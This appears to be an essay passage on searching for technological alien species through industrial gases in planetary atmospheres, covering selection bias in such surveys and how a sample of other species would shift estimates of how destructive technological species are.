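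These findings would help to establish how many technological species there are. To learn how such species behave, an observer would need to detect both their technology and the state of their habitat, preferably more than once. Industrial gases might be evidence of both. In 2014 Henry Lin, Gonzalo Gonzalez Abad and Abraham Loeb studied whether telescopes could detect pollutants in the air of distant planets. Some, such as the refrigerant CFC-11, last for decades, while carbon tetrafluoride lasts for tens of thousands of years. A planet with both gases probably has working factories, but one with only carbon tetrafluoride has probably lost its factories or cleaned them up. An observer could not tell which from the gases alone, though fresh signs of some other technology would suggest a clean-up.

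The choice of planets would matter as much as the instruments. A search for pollution would mainly find species that pollute, since careful ones might be almost invisible, so a survey built on its discoveries would make technological species look worse than they are. Astronomers could reduce this bias by choosing the planets first and reporting everything they found, although they would still miss any civilisation whose traces were too faint to detect. Twenty planets colonised by one species, like twenty islands settled by one people, would also not be twenty independent cases.

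A fairly small sample of other species could outweigh the human example. The observer who began by treating every possible share of destructive species as equally likely would, after seeing only humans, expect about two-thirds of technological species to be destructive. If the next ten independent, fairly chosen species had all kept their planets healthy, that estimate would fall to 15 per cent. These ten cases would change the forecast for humans much less, because there is already so much direct evidence of their behaviour. They could make the moral verdict on humans harsher, though, since humans could no longer argue that any species with their powers would have done the same.
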